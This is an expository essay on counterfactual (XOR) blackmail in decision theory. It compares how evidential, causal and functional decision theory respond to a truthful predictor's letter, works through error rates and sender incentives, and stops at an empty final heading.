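# Counterfactual blackmail: how a truthful but adversarial predictor can exploit an agent

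## What a truthful adversary is, and the decision theories it is used to test

Counterfactual blackmail is a family of problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. In a typical case, a stranger who has always been honest and is very good at predicting what people do writes to a homeowner. He tells her that either she will pay him the sum he asks for or her house already has termites, but not both. He did not bring any termites, and paying him would not remove them. She may still pay because she reasons that paying would be evidence that her house has no termites. She then gets nothing for her money, even though the letter was true.

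The stranger is a predictor, a being or program that forecasts what the agent would do and acts or speaks based on that forecast. He is also a truthful adversary, which means that he never asserts a falsehood but chooses his true statements against the agent's interest. A message is whatever such a predictor tells the agent, and his sending rule is the function that determines, from the facts and his forecasts, whether he sends the message or stays silent. An honest sender is dangerous because he can stay silent. He can withhold the letter whenever it would be false, and whether it would be false depends partly on the homeowner's own reply.

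Predictors in these problems are often infallible, which simplifies the arithmetic. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call it a common misconception that the problems require infallibility. They give the example of a program whose programmers can predict its choices nine times in ten.

The homeowner's choice cannot affect whether she has termites, because that was settled before the stranger wrote his letter. Whether her choice affects which message she gets is a separate and harder question. Her payment comes after the letter, so it cannot change what he sent. But the stranger wrote only after predicting her reply, and he might have sent nothing to a homeowner who would have replied differently. Decision theories disagree about how much weight that last fact should carry.

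### Three theories of "what if"

The three theories at issue all tell the agent to maximize expected utility: take each possible outcome of an act, multiply its value by its probability, add up the products, and choose the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the common formula as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, o is a possible outcome, U(o) is its utility, and x is whatever the agent has observed, such as a letter. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a after observing x. The theories differ in how they construct that scenario.

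Evidential decision theory (EDT) constructs it by ordinary conditioning. The agent supposes she has learned that she does a, and revises all her other beliefs as she would on any piece of news:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

The best act is then the one that would be the best news. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that this approach is attractive partly because it doesn't need the notion of a cause, which many philosophers have thought ill-defined.

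Causal decision theory (CDT), which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the academic standard, tells the agent to hold fixed whatever her act does not cause. A usual way to make this exact is Pearl's "do" operator. Draw a graph of what causes what, cut every link leading into the act, set the act to a, and recompute only the things downstream of it:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

Functional decision theory (FDT), the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, starts from the thought that a decision is the output of a procedure, and that the same procedure can run in more than one place. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, though neither causes the other to do so. A predictor who accurately models the agent's reasoning is in effect a second calculator. An FDT agent who imagines deciding differently therefore imagines the forecast of her decision changing too:

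FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) · U(o)

FDT(x) stands for what the agent's procedure returns when its input is x. The x only marks which input she is considering and is no longer a fact she conditions on. This change in notation accounts for much of what is strange in the theory's advice.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the two calculators subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes it as a kind of control, in which an agent who controls her own algorithm also controls a twin's because it is the same algorithm. FDT is the least finished of the three theories. To apply its formula, the agent needs a graph of what depends on the output of her procedure, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. In the termite case the graph is easy to draw, since the stranger models the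 homeowner and the termites do not.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take box B alone. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

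For an EDT agent, one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000, which looks like a slip.) Two-boxing is strong evidence that box B is empty, so its expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, and she takes one box. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to box B being full, and she uses the same p for both options because her act cannot change the box's contents. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more whatever p is. An FDT agent gets the same two expected values as the EDT agent, but she gets them by supposing that her decision procedure gives a particular output. If it outputs "one box", the forecast changes too, and box B is 99 percent likely to be full.

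| Theory | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| CDT | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

The predictor could be much less accurate than this. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected utility under both EDT and FDT if her accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent.

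Philosophers have argued over the case for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers left richer because they were offered a full box, not because they chose well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the one-boxers' inference to noticing that business-class passengers are rich and concluding that everyone should fly business class. It also gives what seems to be the most persuasive argument for two-boxing. If a friend had seen inside box B and could signal which option would pay more, she would signal "both" whatever she had seen. An agent who knows this appears to have no reason to wait for the signal before taking both boxes.

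Many causal theorists add that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could also pay people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt alphabetical order as a theory of choice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor is different because it pays for a predictable decision, however the agent reaches it, and that decision is up to the agent. They informally call a problem fair when the agent's beliefs about it are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. The termite letter is fair in this sense because the stranger cares whether the homeowner would pay, not which theory of rationality she holds.

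### Messages and policies

The homeowner has already received a letter when she chooses, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem has learned nothing about box B, so it matters how each theory treats an observation. A variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows the difference. The predictor now fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing box B full. Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. Under both EDT and CDT, the agent conditions on what she sees, compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for box B alone, and takes both. A good predictor foresees this, so agents who follow either theory almost always find box B empty. Under FDT, the agent takes only box B, because she reasons that if her decision procedure returned "both boxes" on seeing box B full, she would probably never have seen it full. If she would take both boxes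 on finding box B empty, her expected payoffs are $990,010 for leaving box A when box B is full and $11,000 for taking it.

Here FDT assesses something close to a policy, a rule that fixes the agent's reply to every message she might receive, including messages she never receives. In the version its creators prefer, the agent chooses among whole policies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a card game to show why unreceived messages matter. Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may reveal it. If she reveals every Low card, her reluctance to reveal a card is a reliable sign that it is High. To keep a High card secret, she has to hide Low cards too, but she will see no reason to do so if she considers only the Low card in front of her.

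Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies is never worse than choosing acts one observation at a time, because an agent who chooses policies can always copy the behaviour of one who chooses acts, while the reverse is not always possible. The argument is sound if agents are judged in advance, over everything they might observe. It is less persuasive for an agent who has already seen the full box and must give up $1,000 to stick to the policy. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who has criticized FDT at length, says that it gives "insane recommendations" in this case and in blackmail cases. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that selects policies before considering observations, makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee all the possible situations.

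### Why the tests need an adversary

Newcomb's problem separates CDT from EDT and FDT, but it cannot show what, if anything, is wrong with EDT. David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it chooses acts for what they indicate rather than what they cause. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis about EDT but think he was wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, because FDT and other rivals give the same verdict as EDT there.

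The older case against EDT involves a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent would not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, but CDT and FDT agents would. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the verdict against EDT but consider the example badly confused, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to deter them would not exist.

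The termite letter does not have this weakness. If the letter is true, an agent who pays has no termites and an agent who refuses has them, whatever other people do. An EDT agent who trusts the sender therefore pays, because the sender's honesty guarantees this correlation. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because under both theories, whether the house has termites does not depend on the reply.

### The word "blackmail"

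The phrase "counterfactual blackmail" goes back at least to Soares and Fallenstein's paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first released as a technical report on 16 December 2014, according to MIRI's *New report* (2014). The paper uses it for a case in which the sender does cause the harm. An honest researcher releases a virus that will crash the market unless the agent pays, and he releases it only if he is sure that the agent will pay. The same paper calls a case like the termite letter "Evidential Blackmail". Yudkowsky and Soares later presented versions of the two cases as "mechanical blackmail" and "XOR blackmail" (XOR means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true), and usage has still not settled.

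In ordinary blackmail, the blackmailer threatens to cause harm himself. In *The Blackmail Equation*, a forum post based on a model of Yudkowsky's, a baron tells a countess that he will reveal their affair unless she pays him. Exposure would reduce each person's utility by 100 units, and payment would transfer 10 units from her to him. If he can credibly commit to the threat, she pays and he never has to carry it out. The stranger with the termite letter makes no threat, and he will do nothing to the house whatever the homeowner decides. Yudkowsky objects to calling that case blackmail because that is not what people normally mean by the word.

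The word "blackmail" can mislead. One commenter on the forum post *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* defended EDT by saying that blackmail is "in essence a violent attack", and that any decision theory will do badly in a world where attackers hunt down its followers. That is true of attackers who pick victims by their decision theory, but the stranger has attacked nobody, and he would take money just as readily from a CDT agent if CDT agents were disposed to pay.

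Here, "counterfactual blackmail" means exploitation that depends on what the predictor would have said or done if the agent had replied differently, whether or not the predictor is the source of the harm. This is broader than Soares and Fallenstein's definition.

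## How a true letter gets an evidential agent to pay

The letter problem began as a scheme against a stock-trading program. Fallenstein (2014) described it in *Exploiting EDT* on 10 November of that year, about five weeks before MIRI released its technical report, and gave Soares joint credit for the idea. Fallenstein wanted a better argument against EDT than the smoking lesion. An AI system would know its own utility function, so it would already know whether it had the craving that the lesion produces. Smoking would then give it no further evidence about the lesion, so an EDT agent would smoke. Fallenstein therefore needed a case that would exploit even an agent that knows its own desires.

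The program in the post has invested in a company whose chief executive may be about to resign over a scandal. It estimates a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal and expects to lose $150 million if there is one. An AI researcher has access to the program's source code, is extremely good at predicting how such systems react, and can find out whether the scandal is real. Even if a warning let the program avoid the whole loss, he could sell that information for no more than the program's expected loss of $600,000 (0.4 percent of $150 million). Instead he e-mails the program and asks for $100 million.

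Fallenstein adapted this from an earlier thought experiment about a button that brings a terrible death to whoever presses it. A predictor hands someone the button only if either humanity has flourished and she would press it, or humanity has died out and she would not. If she conditions on having the button, she presses it, because pressing is evidence that humanity survived.

Soares and Fallenstein kept the scandal and its figures, and made the researcher a perfect predictor for simplicity. Yudkowsky and Soares replaced the scandal with termites, which would cost the homeowner $1,000,000, and lowered the demand to $1,000. This cut the demand from two thirds of the possible loss to a thousandth of it, which makes a large difference once the predictor can make mistakes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the same letter and sums as Yudkowsky and Soares.

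### The sending rule

In every version the predictor finds out whether the disaster has happened and forecasts whether the agent would pay on receiving the letter. He then follows this rule:

| Has the disaster happened? | Would the agent pay on receiving the letter? | What the predictor does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Sends the letter |
| No | No | Stays silent |
| Yes | Yes | Stays silent |
| Yes | No | Sends the letter |

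The letter explains the rule and states that one of the two cases in which the predictor sends it is true, but not which one. It is called the "XOR letter" because in each case the answer to exactly one of the table's two questions is "yes".

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange between Soares and a correspondent, treats the rows of this table as four possible worlds. If the homeowner would pay, only two of them are consistent with an accurate predictor: a letter without termites, or termites without a letter. If she would refuse, the consistent worlds are a letter with termites, or neither. Her reply determines which pair is possible. On Soares's account, she is deciding whether to spend $1,000 so that the letter comes only when her house is sound.

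Paying does not even get her better information. Suppose she knew in advance that a perfect predictor was following this rule, and knew how she would respond. If she would pay, a letter would mean that the house was sound, and silence would mean that it had termites. If she would refuse, a letter would mean termites, and silence would mean a sound house. She would learn the truth about her house in both cases, but refusing would cost her nothing.

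The researcher earns nothing from the letters he sends to refusers when there is a real scandal, but the scheme depends on them. Suppose he wrote only to programs that he expected to pay, and only when there was no scandal. A program that received his letter could then be sure that there was no scandal, even if he had misjudged it and it was about to refuse, so an EDT agent would keep its money. Refusing is bad news to the agent only if it believes that the researcher writes to refusers when the scandal is real. Whether a greedy researcher would do so depends on his utility function.

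### Why the agent pays

An EDT agent with the e-mail in front of it compares two expected utilities, each conditional on the e-mail and on one possible reply. With a perfect predictor, the e-mail and a payment together imply that there is no scandal, while the e-mail and a refusal together imply that there is one. In millions of dollars:

EU(pay) = −100 − 150 × P(scandal | e-mail, pay) = −100 − 150 × 0 = −100

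EU(refuse) = −150 × P(scandal | e-mail, refuse) = −150 × 1 = −150

The agent pays. In the termite version the same comparison is between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000.

Neither of these two lines uses the 0.4 percent probability of a scandal. The result would be the same if the agent had put that probability at one in a million, because it can infer from the e-mail and its own reply whether the scandal is real. A perfect predictor can therefore ask for anything up to the full $150 million, however unlikely the disaster. He asks for $100 million, about 167 times the agent's expected loss from the scandal before he wrote.

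The agent is right about the probabilities, since every agent that receives the e-mail and pays turns out to have no scandal. Soares and Fallenstein object to the agent treating this fact as a reason to pay, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay, as they do in the termite case, although they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that some readers may feel tempted to pay anyway.

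Fallenstein at first described the scheme as a way to "money-pump" EDT agents, but dropped the term after a comment from Daniel Dewey. Dewey understood a money pump as a way to extract an arbitrary amount, for instance by leading an agent around a loop of preferences. The letter is more limited, because each demand has to stay below the loss and each new letter needs a new rumour. Dewey described an EDT agent as wanting to manage the news, and said someone could charge it a great deal to do so.

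### Payers and refusers before any letter

The comparison looks very different if it starts before the researcher has written to anyone. Call an agent a payer if its policy is to pay on receiving the letter, and a refuser if its policy is to refuse. Fallenstein's figures and a perfect predictor give these expected losses, although neither the post nor the 2015 paper adds them up:

| Policy | Scandal (0.4 percent) | No scandal (99.6 percent) | Expected loss |
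|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | No letter, loses $150 million | Letter, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuser | Letter, loses $150 million | No letter, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

Under either policy, the agent expects to lose $0.6 million to the scandal itself. A payer also expects to lose $99.6 million to the researcher. In general, a payer's expected loss exceeds a refuser's by the demand multiplied by the chance that a payer gets the letter, and paying brings no offsetting benefit.

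*Cheating Death in Damascus* makes a similar comparison for an FDT agent but slightly overstates the payer's loss. In its formula she loses $1,001,000 if there are termites, as though she had also paid the sender. An accurate predictor would almost never write to a payer whose house has termites, so her loss in that case should be close to $1,000,000. Refusing is still better after this correction.

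An EDT agent can see all this too if it evaluates the policies before learning whether a letter has come. In the lecture notes *XOR Blackmail*, Melas Kyriazi (2023) works through an example with a 10 percent chance of termites, a cost of 100 for getting rid of them, and a demand of 10. The homeowner chooses her policy by flipping a fair coin, so both policies have positive probability and she can condition on either. Before she knows whether a letter has come, her expected payoff is −19 if she is a payer and −10 if she is a refuser. Given that she has received the letter, the sending rule makes her expected payoff −10 if she pays and −100 if she refuses. All four numbers are conditional expectations of the kind that EDT uses, so she prefers to be a refuser until the letter arrives and then prefers to pay.

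Abram Demski pointed out in a comment on Fallenstein's post that an EDT agent that foresaw the scheme would not want to take part. It would block the researcher's calls and send his e-mails to spam. With the figures above, a program that expects to give in would spend up to $99.6 million on such a filter. Fallenstein agreed, and compared the program to a CDT agent who will soon face Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor has examined her, she would gladly pay for a potion that makes her unable to lift more than one box. Both agents foresee that they will make a choice they now regard as bad, and both would pay to prevent it. EDT's defenders disagree about whether it has a less clumsy solution.

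### Predictors who make mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor and call replacing him with a fallible one "a trivial exercise". The formulas and figures below come from doing that exercise and do not appear in any of the papers.

Let q be the probability of the disaster before any letter, L the loss it would cause, and D the demand. The predictor always knows whether the disaster has happened and always follows his rule, but he mispredicts the agent's reply with probability ε. This error rate is the same for payers and refusers, whether or not the disaster has happened. When he mispredicts, any letter he sends is false, although he believed it when he wrote it.

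A payer can receive the letter in two ways. Either there is no disaster and the predictor forecast her reply correctly, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − ε), or there is a disaster and he took her for a refuser, which has probability qε. Hence

P(disaster | letter, pay) = qε / [qε + (1 − q)(1 − ε)]

A refuser receives it if there is a disaster and the forecast is correct, or if there is no disaster and the predictor took her for a payer. Hence

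P(disaster | letter, refuse) = q(1 − ε) / [q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε]

Paying costs D plus L times the probability of disaster given payment. Refusing costs L times the probability of disaster given refusal. An EDT agent therefore pays if and only if

P(disaster | letter, refuse) − P(disaster | letter, pay) > D / L

With ε = 0 the left side is 1, and the agent meets any demand smaller than the loss. With ε = ½ the predictor is guessing, both probabilities equal q, and the agent pays nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends heavily on how likely the disaster was to begin with. For the 2014 example, with q = 0.004 and L = $150 million, the figures are:

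| Error rate | Chance of scandal if the agent pays | Chance of scandal if it refuses | Largest demand the agent would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | Just under $150 million |
| 0.1% | 0.0004% | 80.0% | $120.1 million |
| 0.2% | 0.0008% | 66.7% | $100.1 million |
| 1% | 0.004% | 28.4% | $42.7 million |
| 10% | 0.04% | 3.5% | $5.2 million |

The researcher asks for two thirds of the possible loss, so he needs an error rate below about 0.2 percent, or one mistake in 500 forecasts. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time would fail because scandals are so rare. Out of 100,000 refusers, about 400 would have a scandal, and he would write to 396 of them. He would also write by mistake to 996 of the 99,600 refusers without a scandal. About 72 percent of the refusers who got a letter would therefore have no scandal, so an EDT agent would not pay the $100 million.

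A less accurate predictor can still make money by asking for less. One who is right nine times in ten, like the programmers in Soares and Fallenstein's example, could get up to $5.2 million, more than eight times the loss the agent expected from the scandal before receiving the letter.

In the 2014 example, almost all the damage to the predictor's scheme comes from mistaking refusers for payers, because those mistakes produce the false alarms. If he never made that mistake, he could fail to recognize half of all payers and still collect $100 million from the rest.

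The ε in these formulas is the agent's own estimate of the predictor's error rate. A track record alone could hardly justify an estimate as low as 0.2 percent, because the agent would need to see about 1,500 correct forecasts in a row to rule out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence. Fallenstein's researcher can claim such accuracy more credibly because he can read the source code, but few human victims could have similar grounds for trusting a stranger's forecast.

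The termite letter needs far less. The papers give no probability for the rumour, but at even odds the condition for paying simplifies to

1 − 2ε > D / L = 0.001

An EDT agent then pays if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. This is the accuracy at which one-boxing becomes better in Newcomb's problem, because the two sums of money are again $1,000 and $1,000,000. The threshold does not rise much if termites are less likely:

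| Version | Chance of disaster | Demand as a share of the loss | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | 0.4% | 66.7% | 99.8% |
| Termites in the lecture notes | 10% | 10% | 63.3% |
| Termites, unlikely rumour | 1% | 0.1% | 51.3% |
| Termites, even odds | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

This makes the termite version the better objection to EDT. A defender can dismiss the scandal case by saying that nobody predicts with 99.8 percent accuracy, but someone who knows the homeowner slightly might predict her well enough to get $1,000 from her. She would still have to trust him to know about the termites and to follow his rule.

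### Paying for better news without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein think the XOR letter supports Lewis's charge against EDT, but they prefer a case of their own that needs no exotic predictor. Captors flip a fair coin in private. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light, green for heads and red for tails, that matches the coin 90 percent of the time. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the choice. John is certain that he always decides the same way on seeing red, and he now sees a red light.

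If John does not pay, he is 90 percent confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he may be someone who sees red in both rounds, in which case the second red light is no evidence about the coin because he rigged it, and tails is still 90 percent likely. Or he may have seen green before he saw red, in which case the evidence from the two lights cancels out and tails is 50 percent likely. He cannot tell which round he is in, so his confidence in tails falls somewhere between 50 and 90 percent. An EDT agent who cares much more about torture than about money pays the dollar to be less confident in tails, although paying does not affect the coin. The only forecast involved is John's forecast of his own behaviour.

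The case is weaker than the letter in one respect, because it depends on how people should revise their beliefs when they may have lost their memory. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that their argument fails under the Relevance Limiting Thesis. On this disputed principle, John can learn from the fact that he sees red at least once, but not from the fact that he is seeing it now. Paying would then not make him more confident that he will escape.

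## Honesty as a constraint and as a penalty in the sender's utility function

The XOR letter scheme depends on the predictor sending letters to refusers with termites, even though these letters earn him nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe him as greedy, with a strong reputation for honesty. But greed gives him no reason to write to someone who will not pay, and honesty does not require it, because staying silent is not lying. The papers stipulate that he follows the rule. Whether he would choose to follow it depends on what his honesty consists of and what he gains from each letter.

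### Three versions of honesty

The strictest version limits what the sender is able to say. Let s stand for the facts that make a message true or false, which here are whether the house has termites and whether the homeowner would pay on receiving the letter. Let M(s) be the set of messages that are true when the facts are s. The honesty constraint requires his message m to satisfy

m ∈ M(s)

Silence is always in M(s) because it asserts nothing. The letter is in M(s) only if the homeowner is a payer without termites or a refuser with them. The constraint therefore prevents the sender from writing to payers with termites and to refusers without them, but it never requires a letter.

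The other two versions let him send any message but subtract λ from his utility whenever the message is false. If λ is infinite, no gain can offset the penalty, so he behaves as he would under the constraint. If λ is finite, he lies whenever lying gains him more than λ.

If the predictor can make mistakes, an unlimited penalty for false statements would stop him from ever sending a letter. The letter is partly a forecast, so he cannot be sure it is true when he writes it, and even a tiny chance of an unlimited loss outweighs any payment he could demand. This problem disappears if the penalty applies only when he says something he believes is false, which is closer to what people usually mean by a lie. But a predictor who is honest in this weaker sense will occasionally send a false letter, so his honesty no longer guarantees that a homeowner who gets a letter and refuses to pay has termites.

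All three versions let the sender stay silent without penalty. Kartik et al. (2007) similarly distinguish deception, which they define as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them, from withholding information to exploit a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect. By their definition, the predictor does not deceive a homeowner who pays, because she correctly concludes that her house has no termites.

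### Sellers who can hide the truth but not falsify it

Economists have studied honest but self-interested senders for decades in models of verifiable disclosure, mostly with a seller who knows more than the buyer. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), the seller names a set of possible qualities that must include the true one. A seller who says nothing in effect names the set of all possible qualities, which is true but uninformative.

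Grossman's example is a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If he says there are at least six, a buyer can conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have got a better price by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, she can conclude by the same reasoning that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number his words allow, he does best to state the true number.

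Grossman asked whether a law that forces sellers to disclose information would add anything to a law against lying. His result implies that it would not, provided that buyers reason this way and anyone can check the seller's statements afterwards at no cost. The second condition excludes many claims, such as a promise that a product will make the buyer happy, which a third party cannot check as easily as the weight of a diamond.

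Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer takes the salesman's motives into account and adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming anything he withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those he reported.

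Milgrom's main result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the seller is holding something back. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He says so if he knows that the quality is high, but keeps quiet if he knows that it is low. The buyer cannot distinguish a seller who is hiding low quality from one who has learned nothing, so she thinks somewhat better of the product than it deserves.

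A homeowner who receives the XOR letter could reason like the apple buyer and ask what kind of sender would profit from writing it. If she decides that the sender is a predictor who cares only about money and cannot lie, she will expect her house to be sound, whereas the suspicious apple buyer expects an empty box.

Unlike the number of apples in the seller's box, the truth of the XOR letter depends on how the recipient responds. If the homeowner refuses, she does the opposite of what a predictor of this kind must have expected, and she then has to work out which of her assumptions about him was wrong.

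### Senders who can lie at a price

In another family of models, which economists call cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a scale. In Kartik's model, the sender can lie but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, and a multiplier sets how heavy the penalty is overall. The penalty can come from audits, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying, for which Kartik cites experimental evidence.

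A small example shows what a finite cost does. Suppose the quality of a product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to act on the true quality, while the seller wants her to act as though it were 25 points higher. Each of them loses the square of the distance between her action and the one they want, and the seller also loses the square of any exaggeration. These numbers, put into Kartik's formulas, give the following equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing:

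| True quality | What the seller claims | What the buyer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50 | 28 |
| Above about 66 | 100 | Somewhere from 66 to 100 |

The seller whose quality is 28 incurs a penalty for lying even though the buyer is not deceived. He has to exaggerate because she expects it. If he truthfully claimed 28, she would conclude that the quality was about 11. As the penalty for lying rises, claims approach the truth. If every seller wants to pass for the best, then as the penalty falls towards zero, they all claim to be the best and the buyer learns nothing.

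Kartik then lets the seller stay silent or make vague statements, such as that the quality lies in a certain range. A vague statement incurs no lying penalty if the range contains the true quality. In the equilibria that Kartik constructs, the buyer assumes the lowest quality in the range, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. The XOR letter is vague in this sense because it leaves open which of two situations holds, and a true letter incurs no lying penalty.

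The option of silence also separates rewards for accuracy from penalties for inaccuracy, which are otherwise equivalent. Kartik counts the rewards that stock analysts get for accurate recommendations as part of their cost of lying. That is reasonable if an analyst has to publish something, because losing a bonus for accuracy is then equivalent to paying a fine for inaccuracy. If he can stay silent, the fine only makes silence better than lying, and he needs the bonus to make telling the truth better than silence.

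### When the predictor would follow the rule

None of these papers derives the sending rule from the predictor's own interests. The derivation below and the calculations that build on it are not in the literature.

Suppose the predictor forecasts perfectly. He demands D, and each letter costs him c to send, where 0 < c < D. He loses λ for each false letter and gains b for each true one, whatever the source of that gain. If he stays silent, he gets 0.

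| Termites? | Would she pay? | Is the letter true? | What he gets by writing | When he writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | D + b − c | Always |
| No | No | No | −λ − c | Never |
| Yes | Yes | No | D − λ − c | If λ < D − c |
| Yes | No | Yes | b − c | If b > c |

The sending rule calls for silence towards payers with termites and a letter to refusers with termites. Leaving ties aside, the predictor therefore follows it exactly when

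λ > D − c and b > c

If the predictor demands $1,000 and the letter costs $1 to send, the penalty has to exceed $999, while the reward only has to exceed $1. If he demands more, the penalty has to be larger to keep him honest, but the reward does not.

If we remove the reward (b = 0) but keep the penalty, the predictor writes only to payers without termites. As in the scandal example, an EDT agent who knows this keeps her money. The predictor foresees this, so he does not write to her. A sender motivated only by money and the penalty for lying therefore cannot make the scheme work on agents who understand his motives.

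The table below shows all four combinations. As before, L is the loss from the termites and q is the probability that the house has them. The last column assumes that the agent knows the predictor's incentives and allows for a very small chance that he has misjudged her.

| Penalty | Reward | Who gets a letter | What a letter and a refusal indicate | Largest demand an EDT agent would meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
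| λ > D − c | b > c | Payers without termites, refusers with them | Termites | Just under L |
| λ < D − c | b > c | All payers, refusers with termites | Termites | Just under (1 − q)L |
| λ > D − c | b < c | Payers without termites | A mistaken forecast and no termites | Nothing |
| λ < D − c | b < c | All payers | A mistaken forecast; termites as likely as before | Nothing |

The reward matters more than the penalty. A predictor with a sufficient reward and no penalty will lie to payers who have termites, so he is not a truthful adversary, but he can still get money from an EDT agent who knows what he is doing. If she pays, her chance of having termites stays at q, but if she refuses, she almost certainly has them. His lies to payers do not change what a refusal indicates, so she still has reason to pay. If q is one half, she would pay up to $500,000 to avoid a loss of $1,000,000. Honesty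 towards payers raises the most he can charge from (1 − q)L to L. In the scandal case, where q is 0.4 percent, it adds only $0.6 million to a maximum demand of $149.4 million.

A penalty can also be too large. Suppose the predictor expects 1 percent of his forecasts to be wrong and pays λ for every false letter, even if he believed it. Let the demand be $1,000, the cost of sending $1 and the reward $2. If he writes to an apparent refuser with termites, there is a 1 percent chance that she will pay, which would make the letter false. He expects to gain from writing to her only if λ is less than $1,098, and he refrains from lying to apparent payers with termites only if λ is more than about $999. A reward of $50 raises the upper limit to $5,850, so a predictor who makes mistakes needs either a penalty within a narrow range or a larger reward.

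### What a refusal would tell the homeowner

Suppose a homeowner has received the letter and is considering refusing to pay. If she is certain that the letter is true, she has to conclude that refusing would mean she has termites. If she is instead certain that the predictor writes only when he expects to be paid and would not knowingly lie, she has to conclude that refusing would mean he misjudged her and her house is sound. Given the same letter and demand, an EDT agent pays in the first case and refuses in the second.

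Suppose the homeowner is certain that the letter is true, that the sender writes only for money and that he never misjudges anyone. Then she cannot receive the letter and refuse, so refusing has probability zero. EDT's formula assigns no value to such an act, so she cannot use it to compare paying with refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an EDT agent who is certain that she will take $1 when she could take $100. She takes the $1 because she cannot imagine taking the $100. By that reasoning, the homeowner would pay because she could not evaluate refusing.

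With less than complete certainty, she can calculate. Let μ be the probability that the predictor follows the full sending rule. Otherwise he is a pure profit-seeker who writes only to predicted payers without termites. Let ε again be his error rate. Then

P(termites | letter, refuse) = qμ(1 − ε) / [qμ(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε]

P(termites | letter, pay) = qμε / [qμε + (1 − q)(1 − ε)]

With μ = 1, these are the formulas for a fallible predictor who certainly follows the rule. The probability of termites given a refusal goes to 1 as ε shrinks to zero with μ fixed and positive, and to 0 as μ shrinks to zero with ε fixed and positive. This probability depends mainly on the ratio of μ to ε. The homeowner is comparing two unlikely explanations of her own refusal. Either the predictor writes to refusers even though they pay him nothing, or he mistook her for a payer.

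In the termite case, at even odds and with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, an EDT agent pays $1,000 if she thinks there is even about a 1 in 100,000 chance that he follows the full rule. In the scandal case, with an error rate of 0.1 percent, the trading program pays $100 million only if it assigns the full rule a probability of at least about one half. The argument that a greedy predictor would not write to refusers is therefore a good defence against the demand for $100 million but a poor one against the demand for $1,000.

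CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay regardless of what they believe about the predictor's motives, although those beliefs may change how likely they think termites are.

### Where the reward could come from

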